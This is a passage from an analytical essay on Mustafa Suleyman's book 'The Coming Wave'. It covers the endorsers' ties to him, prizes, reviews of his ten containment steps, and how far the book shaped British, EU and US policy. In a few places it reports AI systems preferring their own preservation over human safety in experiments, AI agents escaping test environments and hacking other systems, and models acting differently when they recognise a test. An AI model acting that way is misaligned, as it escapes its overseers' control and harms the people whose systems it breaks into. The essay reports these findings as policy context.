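Three of the four technology executives on the list, Hoffman, Gates and Schmidt, had invested in Suleyman's company, Inflection AI. They took part in its first round, which raised $225 million early in 2022. With Microsoft and Nvidia, they also led a $1.3 billion round that the company announced on 29 June 2023, ten weeks before the book came out (Inflection AI, 2023). The company did not name any of the other 28 endorsers as investors.

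Hoffman has the closest tie to Suleyman. He founded Inflection with Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and was a partner at Greylock, the venture capital firm that Suleyman joined after Google and where Inflection began. His endorsement on the website praises Suleyman as the co-founder of "not one but two major contemporary AI companies", the second of which Hoffman also co-founded. The website bills Hoffman as co-founder of LinkedIn and Inflection, but the British paperback mentions only LinkedIn and cuts the sentence about the two companies.

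Gates had a commercial reason to care about what Inflection was building. Shin and Kahn (2023), in *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I. unicorn*, quoted him saying in a May 2023 talk that whoever won "the personal agent" would have "the big thing", because people would stop visiting search engines and Amazon. Inflection's chatbot Pi was an early, rather limited attempt at such an assistant. Schmidt also had an older link to Suleyman, since he was Google's executive chairman when it bought DeepMind.

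In March 2024 Suleyman left for Microsoft under what Fortune (2024) called a highly unusual deal, while Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. Gates's review that December therefore praised a book by the head of AI at Microsoft, which Gates had co-founded and whose board he had left in 2020. The text of the review mentions Suleyman's work at both Inflection and Microsoft, but not Gates's own investment.

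Some of the academic endorsers had weaker ties to Suleyman. O'Sullivan directs the Belfer Center, a Harvard institute for international security, which lists Suleyman as a senior fellow in a profile from his time at Inflection. Allison is a former director of the center. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, also has a profile of Suleyman. Li co-directs the institute, and Brynjolfsson works there.

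None of this shows that anyone was insincere. Their good opinion of Suleyman may well have come first, since people who think highly of him are likely to invest in his company, offer him a fellowship and enjoy his book. Not every investor endorsed the book. Demis Hassabis, Suleyman's co-founder at DeepMind, invested in Inflection in 2022 but isn't on the list of endorsers. Investors may also have known better than most people whether Suleyman understood the technology.

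Hoffman, Gates and Schmidt had ties to Suleyman and stood to gain if the public came to see him as the trustworthy face of AI, so their praise shouldn't be counted as three independent judgments. Buyers of the paperback can't learn this from its praise pages, which describe the men only as a co-founder of LinkedIn, the co-founder of Microsoft and a former head of Google. For the many endorsers with no visible link to Suleyman, the larger problem is selection. The publishers chose which remarks to print, so 31 positive ones would be weak evidence of the book's quality even if all 31 writers were strangers to him.

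### Prizes and lists

*The Coming Wave* reached the shortlist for the 2023 Business Book of the Year Award, which the *Financial Times* runs with the investment company Schroders. According to Schroders (2023), nine judges chose the shortlist, looking for "compelling and enjoyable insight into modern business issues". The other contenders included Ed Conway's *Material World*, about the raw materials that modern economies depend on.

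Amy Edmondson's *Right Kind of Wrong* won the prize. Modern Diplomacy's *Why Learning to Fail Can Teach Us to Thrive* (2023) described it as a book about "intelligent failure" and taking more sensible risks. Suleyman's eighth step, in which engineers share their failures openly, draws on a similar idea. LoveReading reported that Edmondson received £30,000 and each runner-up received £10,000. The shortlisting is a real distinction for a first book, but the "compelling and enjoyable" criterion concerns writing and relevance, and the judges did not have to decide whether anyone can contain AI. The prize also isn't very strictly about business. Sophie Roell, the editor of Five Books, recommended its shortlists to people who want to catch up with the world, and added that "one or two useful books" for managers also feature.

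The American publisher also advertises that the book won the Inc. Non-Obvious Book Award and was a finalist for a prize from the bookseller Porchlight.

The books-of-the-year lists are longer and less selective. The British paperback cites the *Economist*, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, *Prospect* and the *Sunday Times*. The American description cites the first three, plus CNN, Bloomberg, Politico Playbook, *CEO Magazine* and Semafor. Together they cite ten publications. A place on such a list can mean anything from a considered choice to a one-sentence recommendation, and the *Economist*'s choice counts for less than the others because of Suleyman's tie to the paper.

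### Sales

The book sold well from the start. Penguin calls it a *New York Times* bestseller and an "instant" *Sunday Times* bestseller, both in September 2023, the month of publication. According to *About Mustafa Suleyman*, on Suleyman's own site, publishers have translated it into 32 languages. Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for a military journal, was wrong to think it unlikely to find many readers outside technology circles.

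The number of copies sold is less clear. The words "The international bestseller" appear on the paperback's cover without a sales figure. Bestseller lists rank books against whatever else is selling that week, so the sales needed to qualify vary from week to week. An "instant" bestseller often owes its early sales to advance orders and publicity, because most buyers haven't yet had time to read the book or recommend it to friends.

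Even an exact sales figure would be a poor measure of influence. Many people buy serious non-fiction and never finish it, and those who do may disagree with it or may already have held the same opinion. A book can also influence policy through very few copies. If one of the heads of state to whom Gates recommended the book read it and changed a law as a result, that would matter more than ten thousand ordinary sales.

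The book's timing also makes it harder to judge from sales whether it influenced politicians. It came out less than a year after ChatGPT, when newspapers were covering AI heavily and governments were already preparing to regulate it. Public interest in AI would have both raised the book's sales and pushed politicians to act, even if no politician had read it.

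## Reviews in policy, military and academic journals

Specialist reviewers mostly agreed with Suleyman that advanced AI and biotechnology would be hard to control, but they mostly doubted his ten steps. The reviewers included officers and defence researchers in the United States, India and Pakistan, as well as economists and law librarians. Himadri Bose (2024) reviewed the book for *India Quarterly*, a journal of international affairs, and William Hubick (2024) reviewed it for the *Military Chaplaincy Review*.

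Most of the journal reviews run to three or four printed pages, so a reviewer who doubts all of Suleyman's ten steps has room to argue about only one or two. Other scholars may have made little use of the reviews. By one count, Puspa Damai's review had 702 downloads but only one citation.

### The wave metaphor

Mitcham and Fuchs called the book informative and bold but "ultimately unsatisfying". They summarized Suleyman's history as successive waves of agricultural, mechanical, chemical and electrical invention, which people either ride or sink beneath. They wrote that professional historians of technology would find the wave metaphor "simplistic", but didn't say why.

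The most likely objection is that the wave metaphor makes technology seem to move by itself, when in fact people decide which technologies to fund, buy, license and refuse. People can only get out of a wave's way, so a reader who accepts the metaphor has partly accepted that containment will fail before looking at any evidence.

Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, develop this objection at length in *Making AI Inevitable*. They distinguish forecasters who think AI will probably transform society from those who think it inevitably will. They put Suleyman in the second group, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who believes that accelerating progress is built into the history of the universe. They argue that Suleyman avoids that claim only by turning technology itself into "a Promethean monolith living out its own inevitable fate". They also notice that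 he wavers between treating exponential growth as a property of technology and explaining it by demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives.

The ten steps in the book's last chapter would be futile if technology grew by its own nature. Suleyman's proposals depend on incentives driving that growth, because governments can change incentives, and several of the steps try to do so. A wave is a poor metaphor for growth driven by incentives.

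The criticism weakens his forecast less, because competition between states and companies is a good reason to expect AI to spread even without the metaphor. Sceptics have also relied too heavily on fitted curves. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to settle at around 72%. Adoption in the United States is now about 92%.

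Their most practical point is that believing a technology is inevitable can help bring it about. Companies and governments that expect a rival to build it anyway have a strong reason to build it first. Suleyman wants to slow that race, but his central image of a wave may encourage it.

### The moon and the ghetto

Suleyman calls for "an Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety" as part of his first step. Mitcham and Fuchs took this as their main example of what was "deeply naive and unrealistic" in the proposals. They borrowed a contrast from the economist Richard Nelson, who asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could land people on the moon could not lift its inner cities out of poverty. They wrote that Apollo was a daunting piece of engineering, but that an international programme on AI safety would be a "wicked problem". Planners use that term for a problem that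 people can't agree how to define and that has no clear point at which it is solved.

The contrast dates back to the moon landing. Shortly before the launch in July 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy brought a group of poor families to confront Thomas Paine, the head of NASA. Paine told them that poverty made Apollo "look like child's play", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*. Other officials were less modest and tried to solve the "urban crisis" with planning and budgeting methods from the missile and space programmes, according to von Hoffman's paper for Harvard's housing research centre.

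Nelson (2002) argued in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* that money only partly explains why practical knowledge advances faster in some fields than in others. It advances quickly where people can try a well-defined change, get a clear, reliable answer about whether it worked, and repeat it elsewhere. Controlled tests also have to predict what happens in ordinary use, as wind tunnel tests did for aircraft. Lime juice prevented scurvy long before anybody knew about vitamins, and other ships could copy the treatment because lime juice is easy to specify. Teaching has none of these advantages. A method that succeeds in one classroom often fails in the next, nobody can say exactly what the first teacher did, and the results may take years to appear.

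Nelson and the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz later condensed this into three rules for when a technical fix is likely to work, which ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarised:

1. The technology itself embodies most of the link between cause and effect, as a vaccine does.
2. People can judge the results by clear criteria that few dispute.
3. Research improves a standard technical core that already exists.

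AI safety partly passes. Researchers can copy a model exactly, run an experiment on it thousands of times and get an answer the same day, which education researchers cannot do. They can test, for instance, whether a new safeguard stops the model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. But laboratory results are a less reliable guide to behaviour in use, because the public will try things no tester thought of, and a capable system may behave differently when it recognises a test. The field has no agreed measure of when a system is safe enough, and no core method as dependable as a vaccine.

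Mitcham and Fuchs quoted Suleyman's call for work on both AI safety and biosafety but argued only about AI. The case for a technical fix is stronger in biosafety. Vaccines are Nelson and Sarewitz's own model of a successful technical fix, and any serious defence against an engineered pathogen would include them.

Nelson's contrast refutes the comparison with Apollo, but not the proposal to spend much more on safety. President Kennedy could set a deadline for the moon landing because engineers knew roughly what they had to build, whereas nobody could honestly set one for safe AI. Nelson and Sarewitz still said that research which breaks the three rules should go ahead, as long as it is honestly described as a long-term search for fundamental knowledge with "a significant chance of failure". In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) was still asking how to speed up progress where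 there had been very little, and gave global warming as an example of a problem that needed it.

Nelson thought that spending heavily to improve practice in a poorly understood field would probably waste money, which is a warning for anyone who gets an Apollo-sized budget. For AI, that would favour research into how the systems work ahead of a crash programme to build safeguards on top of them.

Mitcham and Fuchs also overstated what Suleyman proposed. He does not call for an international programme in the sentence they quoted, and one rich country could pay for safety research by itself, as America paid for Apollo. His other nine steps are mostly about institutions and politics, so he evidently didn't think engineering would be enough.

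### Who would enforce global rules

The two reviewers made a stronger case on enforcement. They granted that European and American lawmakers had begun to act along the lines of the sixth and seventh steps, on government and alliances. But they doubted that either group could lead the whole world, and asked whether any conceivable country or multilateral body could detect and prevent dangerous development everywhere. Suleyman partly concedes this in a passage they quote, where he admits that there is no functional "we" to fix the problems technology creates and proposes to build one.

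*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), a review essay on three other books, gives reasons to share their doubt. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, was the principal researcher for the United Nations' advisory body on AI. He sees "no appetite" for anything as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not even mention an agency for AI. The seven wealthy democracies of the G7 had joined all the prominent international efforts the advisory body examined, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. The nuclear comparison is also technically weak, because atomic bombs need specific materials and are expensive to build and hard to hide.

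The history in his essay is a little more encouraging. Between 1920 and 1950, campaigners in Britain and the United States tried to put aviation and atomic energy under international control, and some of them wanted a world air force. They failed, but more modest oversight of civil aviation and atomic energy followed. Suleyman's proposed treaties could also fail but still lead to some modest oversight.

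Joshua Huminski, a national security specialist at a Washington think tank, reached a gloomier conclusion in Diplomatic Courier. He rated the chance of a global convention on AI weapons as "very slim" and thought people might manage to contain only the damage, for instance by easing hardship after AI has destroyed jobs. Limiting the damage afterward is a reasonable fallback for unemployment but not for engineered pathogens.

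Wing Commander A Pichipoo Raja (2025), who reviewed the book for India's *Air Power Journal*, thought it did "a brilliant job" of identifying the risks but found nothing new in the remedies. He also thought some of the remedies clashed with the book's own account of the technology. Suleyman shows that sequencing a human genome cost a billion dollars in 2003 and less than a thousand in 2022, and that an individual can buy gene-editing tools for under $2,000. Raja concluded that governments could not enforce any of the proposed policies on non-state actors, who are the most dangerous users.

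He is right about treaties, since terrorist groups won't sign them. Choke points work differently because they bind suppliers. A company that sells synthetic DNA or rents out computing power can be located and can lose its licence, whoever its customers are. This protection weakens as equipment gets cheaper and people can do more at home, which is the trend Suleyman describes.

In *Joint Force Quarterly*, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), a US Army scientist and an army colonel, wrote that Suleyman was "spot on" about the containment problem but wrong to rely on the nation-state. They argued that no country could expect to contain such a spread of power alone, so states would have to give up some sovereignty, whether to a world government or through lesser measures. They saw competition between states as a choice that people can change.

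That understates Suleyman's call for alliances and treaties. It also makes the political problem harder, since governments that won't accept inspectors are unlikely to accept a loss of sovereignty. Each state may be free to stop competing, but stopping is risky if the others continue.

### Too alarmist or too hopeful

Worley, reviewing the book for Air University Press, the US Air Force's academic publisher, wrote that it "overstates the threat of AI and synthetic biology" and offers containment options that "Suleyman admits are unrealistic to implement". The second criticism isn't quite fair, because Suleyman admits that nobody has a plan sure to work but doesn't call his own steps unrealistic. Worley put it better later in the review, crediting Suleyman with acknowledging the "near impossibility" of the effort and admirably persisting.

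Worley judged most or all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost involved. This objection, like Shapiro's about expense, is only as strong as the case that Suleyman exaggerates the danger. Worley complained that Suleyman dwells on worst cases, such as surveillance states and companies with the power of the old East India Company, and neglects the chance that societies will adapt gradually. He also thought Suleyman repeats his main points so often that the book can read as "a desperate attempt" to support them. These complaints are mostly about balance and style. His final argument, that the future is hard to predict and the wave "may or may not come to pass", gives no reason to think the forecast is too high rather than too low.

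Like Gregory in *HackSpace*, Worley complained that the book lacks a detailed discussion of synthetic biology. This complaint deserves more weight because Suleyman's worst scenario depends on the technology.

Mitcham and Fuchs thought Suleyman was too hopeful, and wondered whether he was himself practising pessimism aversion. Like Worley, they called his steps unrealistic, but they disagreed with Worley about how serious the danger is. Worley's view implies that the danger is smaller than Suleyman says, so it matters less that his remedies are out of reach. Mitcham and Fuchs's view is darker than Suleyman's own, because it implies that the danger is grave and nobody has a way to meet it.

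The reviewer for the Society of Professional Economists took a third position. He was unconvinced by the book's warning but approved of its remedy. He found "little analysis or reasoning" in the book and asked where the robot plumbers were if change was accelerating. Yet he thought the containment proposals "make sense", because new technology can create problems that call for some government regulation. Suleyman's proposals for audits and safety rules can therefore win support from people who do not believe that AI might end in catastrophe.

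### Whether the ten steps are realistic

Other readers viewed the steps much more favorably. Huminski called them "generally sensible" in Diplomatic Courier, and John Little, who has worked on forecasts of AI's impact, praised them on his website as "politically realistic". In August 2026, a reviewer for MFDF (2026), an American association for directors of investment funds, called the half of the book on containment "the most impactful".

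Part of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Huminski thought the steps would help if governments took them, but mostly doubted that governments would. Khansa Qureshi (2023), of an aerospace and security think tank in Islamabad, similarly found the plan thorough but thought everything depended on carrying it out, and repeated the description of it as a "utopian dream".

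Suleyman might accept some of this criticism. Susanna Winter (2024), who reviewed the book for a journal of law librarians, recalled that he had described it to the *Guardian* as a provocation and asked readers to improve the plan. This attitude is attractive, but it makes the plan hard to criticise, because he can welcome any objection as a contribution.

The steps also differ in how much agreement they need. One government can fund safety research, require audits or restrict chip exports, and governments have since tried versions of several steps. A treaty needs rivals to sign it and keep to it. The tenth step, coherence, is the least likely to happen because it needs all the others to work together. "Unattainable" is therefore a fair description of the full programme, but not of several of its steps.

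Suleyman's own argument implies that implementing half of the programme won't make anyone safe if a single small laboratory can cause a catastrophe. Doing so may still slow things down, and he calls buying time "invaluable" in a passage that Mitcham and Fuchs quote.

### How reviewers used "containment"

Reviewers often changed the meaning of Suleyman's central term. Junaid Jahangir (2024), in a journal of economics education, stayed closest to the book's own definition, and included redirecting research and keeping technology from harmful people. Khooshabeh and Underwood applied the word to the unforeseen consequences of people's new powers, and Huminski to the damage. For Winter it meant responsible and ethical use. (She also turned "pessimism aversion" nearly upside down, using it for people who want to restrict AI.)

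Worley asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether it agreed with the book, and it replied that it couldn't give a definite yes or no and didn't form opinions as people do. He took the answer as an example of technological containment, since Google had limited what the chatbot could say. It is a very small example, because such limits don't stop anyone else from building a chatbot without them.

Suleyman defines "containment" broadly, which invites this variety. He also uses a narrower term, "technical containment". In a passage copied out by a LibraryThing reader, it covers laboratory measures such as sandboxes, off switches and air gaps (keeping a computer off any network). Computer scientists already used "containment" in roughly this sense, to mean confining a program so that it can't affect other systems.

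Scholars writing about AI more generally, rather than reviewing the book, made less use of Suleyman's wider sense of "containment". Fisher and Severini discuss his forecast as a claim about inevitability. When Chesterman calls the applications of AI "difficult to contain", he means only that they are hard to keep within bounds.

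## Traces of the book in government

An official can praise a book without citing it in a speech or report or changing a policy because of it, yet praise is often treated as evidence of influence. The Coming Wave was published with an endorsement from Kevin Rudd, then Australia's ambassador in Washington, but the endorsement doesn't show that anyone in Canberra read the book or changed a law because of it.

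Web searches of British and American legislative records for the book's title and Suleyman's name found only one clear use of his argument by a legislator, who did not name the book. The searches may have missed others, because search engines index some debates badly and the searches did not cover Australia, Canada or the European Parliament.

### Mentions in parliament

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, credited Suleyman with having "articulated the containment problem" in a House of Lords debate on the risks of AI on 8 January 2026. The debate is recorded as *AI Systems* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of British parliamentary debates. He said the problem is that AI's "inherent tendency towards autonomy" makes traditional methods of containment insufficient.

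This misstates the book's argument. Suleyman's containment problem applies to phonographs and refrigerators as much as to AI, and autonomy is only one of his four features. Clement-Jones turned the idea into a claim about AI escaping human control, which fitted the rest of his list. He had just cited the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on systems that chose their own preservation over human safety in experiments, and Stuart Russell on the control problem. He also said DeepMind had two founders, including Suleyman, when it had three. He was probably working from memory or a short briefing.

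In the speech, Clement-Jones described Russell's problem as how to "maintain power over entities more powerful than us". Russell's endorsement on the website of The Coming Wave similarly refers to how to "retain power over entities far more powerful than ourselves". Russell has used versions of this phrase in talks for years, so the similar wording is weak evidence that Clement-Jones took it from the endorsement.

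Clement-Jones cited Suleyman, among others, as evidence that experts are worried. He then asked the government for binding legislation, better training in AI and a plan for AI's energy use, none of which depends on the containment problem. Lord Leong, who replied for the government, mentioned neither Suleyman nor containment. He said regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general AI "a free pass", and Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

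In another debate, in July 2024, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked the new government to prepare for mass unemployment "as the AI wave starts to wash over the world". Hansard's *King's Speech (4th Day)* (2024) shows that he took his forecasts from McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and Elon Musk, and a wave is too common an image to be evidence that he drew on Suleyman's book. Four months earlier, the Lords had debated a bill from Lord Holmes of Richmond to create an AI authority. In Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024), the first four speakers cited the accountants PwC, two research institutes and the government's policy papers, but not Suleyman.

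There is even less evidence from the United States. In November 2023, Roll Call's *Capitol Hill insiders share their favorite books to read in 2023* listed recommendations from people in and around Congress, none of whom chose *The Coming Wave*. Senator Todd Young, who was then helping to lead the Senate's work on AI, picked a history of Ronald Reagan and the Cold War. Only ten of the more than 100 people the newspaper asked had replied, so the list can't show that the book lacked readers in Washington.

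The reviews by Worley, Khooshabeh and Underwood on military websites are personal opinions, not official use of the book. Worley's included a disclaimer that his views did not reflect US government policy.

### Suleyman's access to officials

Suleyman could reach policymakers without the book. In July 2023, about six weeks before it came out, his company Inflection and six others signed voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test the security of their systems internally and externally, guard against theft by insiders, and make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that a seat at the table allowed companies like his to "shape the distribution of outcomes".

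He had also met Jen Easterly, who ran America's cybersecurity agency, to talk about who should test AI models. He had come to doubt that academics could do it, because a doctoral student who learned a company's secrets might soon take them to a competitor. He preferred penetration testers, firms that companies already hire to break into their computers and report the flaws. These firms have a commercial reason to keep secrets, and governments have long trusted them with sensitive work. They could still say publicly whether a company met a given standard.

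When Wiblin asked what should become compulsory, Suleyman named three measures. The first was a "scale audit", in which a company discloses the size of its latest model. The second was rules to stop models from coaching people through making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The third was for companies to keep their models out of election campaigns, so that Pi, for instance, would refuse to compare two candidates. He conceded that people would use freely available models for campaigning anyway, and said the aim was to make it harder and "maybe even a little bit more taboo".

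His proposals for international bodies date from the same months. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI Power Paradox*, an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published in August, argued for three of them. A scientific panel, on the model of the United Nations' climate panel, would give governments an agreed account of what AI can do and what risks it carries. An arms-control arrangement would restrain competition between the United States and China. A third body would respond when AI caused serious disruption, much as the Financial Stability Board watches for dangers to the world's banks. In October 2023 Suleyman and Eric Schmidt made the case for the scientific panel in the *Financial Times*. (Bremmer, a political scientist, and Schmidt both endorsed the book.)

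Governments have since created something close to that panel. After the Bletchley summit, Bengio led an international scientific report on AI safety, and the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. But the idea was several years old when Suleyman took it up. France and Canada had announced an international panel on AI, also modeled on the climate panel, in December 2018.

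Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and Inflection was among the companies invited. The technology secretary said that week, in the *Secretary of State speech to AI Fringe*, that she was confident the participants would "build a new international consensus". Suleyman had hoped for something firmer, and had told 80,000 Hours that the summit might put parts of the White House commitments "on a legislative path". He also mentioned audits and the sharing of good practice between companies.

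Suleyman had stated publicly what he wanted from the summit, and his company had a place there. The summit produced a declaration and a plan for governments to help test new models, but nearly three years later no British legislation had followed. A House of Lords Library briefing notes that Britain has no regulation or legislation specific to AI. When peers raised the subject again on 16 July 2026, the government pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of its AI Security Institute, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

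### Audits

Calls for outside audits were already common when Suleyman's second step was published. On 24 July 2023 Fairfax gave the Lords a list of good practices that included "red teaming, third-party audits" and incident reporting. (Red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses.) The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of large general models. Little of this was in force yet. The main exception was China, whose rules for public chatbots took effect that August and required some providers to carry out security assessments.

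The EU now has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) sets out these powers. They go well beyond a scale audit, which would show officials how large a model is but not what it will do.

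The first big test of these powers may depend on whether the Act covers AI systems still being tested, an issue Suleyman anticipated in his definition of containment. In early December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) described an argument by some lawyers that the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover such tests. If they are right, the Act applies too late to provide the control Suleyman wants, which is control "at any stage" of a technology's development.

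President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests, a requirement close to the scale audit Suleyman had described a month earlier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it.

The White House has since returned to voluntary promises. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The deadline implements an accord the companies signed with Trump in September. Microsoft, where Suleyman runs the AI business, signed the 2023 commitments but is not among the six.

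An auditor hired by the company it inspects resembles the penetration testers Suleyman discussed with Easterly. Both depend on their clients' fees, which gives them a reason to keep clients' secrets, an advantage in Suleyman's view, but also a reason to be lenient. Much will depend on the minimum standards for internal controls, due by the end of January 2027. Suleyman wanted the promises of 2023 to become law, and for now the accord falls short of that.

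### Chips

The chip controls are the clearest case of a policy that the book could not have caused, since the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, eleven months before publication. Suleyman told Wiblin that the controls amounted to "a declaration of economic war", and estimated that having to use the weaker H800 chip, which Nvidia could still sell to China, slowed Chinese developers by 30% to 50%. Buyers could make up the difference by linking more chips together. He expected the next generation of chips, which China would not get at all, to matter far more.

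Washington closed the H800 loophole in October 2023, but the policy hasn't tightened steadily. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked another reduced-performance chip, the H20, then allowed its sale again within months. A newer rule addresses Chinese companies' use of powerful chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026).

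This rule may well buy time. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such data centres entirely. This is roughly the effect Suleyman hopes a choke point will have.

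Suleyman, however, wants governments to slow the technology so that safety research and institutions can catch up. American governments have used export controls to slow China while leaving American companies free to go as fast as they can. Suleyman also predicted retaliation, and in October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026).

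### Expertise inside the state

Suleyman's sixth step is for governments to understand and build technology themselves instead of relying on companies to explain it. Britain has made a lot of progress on understanding technology, and it began before the book came out. In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose* called for more technical expertise in government and for a national laboratory to work on safe AI with companies and other countries. By the time of Fairfax's speech that July, the government had appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair a taskforce on advanced models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that autumn and later the AI Security Institute.

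Leong told the Lords in January 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and companies were using its findings to strengthen their safeguards. The institute was also backing a project that would award up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. A separate Sovereign AI Unit, with about £500 million in funding, supports British start-ups. DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, an account of a speech by the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, presents both bodies as examples of a state that can move quickly.

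The institute can advise, but it can't stop the release of a dangerous model. Fairfax had praised its senior staff in March 2024 while warning that "this body is not a regulator". Suleyman's sixth step also includes licensing the most advanced systems, which Britain does not do. It has carried out only the less contentious half of the step, building government's understanding of the models.

The institute is probably still the part of British policy that most closely matches the book. It does what Suleyman wanted a state to do, and other countries have copied it. But the taskforce already had its chair before *The Coming Wave* went on sale.

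### Treaties

Governments have done least about the seventh step. A European treaty on AI, which drafters began work on in 2022, opened for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and largely leaves out national security. No treaty gives inspectors the right to enter an AI company or limits what the company may build.

Politicians have shared the reviewers' doubts about whether a global system for governing AI is possible. In the debate on Holmes's bill, a Conservative peer said that the world ideally needed "some global architecture" for AI, but he pointed to the strain on the UN and the World Trade Organisation and to the divide between democracies and autocracies. He preferred to look for the "lowest common denominators" that countries could accept.

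Some campaigners now want stricter limits on AI than Suleyman's proposed treaties, which would let development continue under control. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government what plans it had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He opened by thanking ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, "for the support it is giving me" (Hansard, 2026).

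### Agreement and influence

Agreement with the book can easily be mistaken for its influence, as a US Senate hearing shows. On 19 September 2023, two weeks after the American edition appeared, Senator Mitt Romney listed ways to prevent the worst harms from AI: an international agreement, a new federal agency, expert testing before a model's release, and tracking of powerful chips. These correspond to Suleyman's seventh, sixth, second and third steps. One of the witnesses, Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS, then made an argument very like Suleyman's about asymmetry. He said falling costs have put abilities that once belonged to large governments within reach of small groups and even individuals.

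Anyone who had just read *The Coming Wave* would have recognised nearly all of this. But the hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), points to other sources. Romney said he was repeating proposals from discussions he had heard, and that senators had been getting briefings from "various luminaries in the technology community". Suleyman may have been one of them, in which case he influenced senators in person rather than through the book. Romney also wasn't fully persuaded by the proposals, and did not know whether an international agreement or control of chips was realistic.

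Allen drew on his time at the Pentagon and his own research, and he gave more specific examples than he would have needed to repeat someone else's argument. During the battle of Mosul in 2016, Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in a month, using drones that typically cost $650. The American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, whereas in the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo carried out many of the steps needed to make such weapons with a handful of trained scientists. The cult failed, but Allen thought gene editing had since made such work much easier.

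Suleyman and these officials belonged to overlapping circles, which makes a shared source of ideas likely. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, endorsed the book. He also testified at a House hearing on AI in June 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), before the book went on sale. Jeff Alstott, one of his researchers, appeared with Allen at the Senate hearing and warned that AI could help a lone attacker cause a pandemic. If RAND and Suleyman recommend the same thing, either may have persuaded the other, or both may have learned it from the same people.

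Government may also have influenced the book. Suleyman wrote about choke points after Washington had restricted chip exports, and about audits when European legislators were already debating them, so he was describing policy as well as proposing it. This makes the book's programme more realistic than some reviewers allowed, including the one in Issues in Science and Technology, but it also makes later laws weaker evidence that the book had any effect.

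Events explain much of what governments did after 2023. Even if Suleyman had never written the book, the Commission would have an obvious reason to investigate two companies whose agents broke into other people's computers. Rapid progress in AI also gave officials everywhere the same reasons to act at the same time.

Participants have sometimes recorded what influenced them. Hunt named the group that was helping him. Holmes told the Lords that many of the principles in his bill came from the government's White Paper. The senators who followed up the hearing left the clearest record. Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* announced a plan in 2024 for federal oversight of the hardware, development and release of the most advanced models. Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme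 AI Risks* then presented a bill, "crafted based on" that framework, to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Neither Holmes's bill nor the senators' became law.

Comparable evidence for *The Coming Wave* would be an official paper that cites the book as the reason for a particular measure, or a draft that changed after a minister read the book. Briefing notes, diaries and interviews with the people who wrote a law could show this, and freedom of information requests might uncover some of these records. A law that copied an idea found only in the book would also suggest influence, but most of Suleyman's proposals are too widely shared to be traced to him. Even his demand that companies spend a fifth of their research budgets on safety resembled OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on aligning superintelligence.

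The most promising lead is Bill Gates's remark that he recommended the book to heads of state. He didn't say which ones, or whether any of them read it.

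## What the book says about AI that acts against human wishes

Some critics, mostly people who work on AI safety, say Suleyman writes little in *The Coming Wave* about AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. He does give the subject very little space, but he states the danger several times and in strong terms.

### Counting the pages

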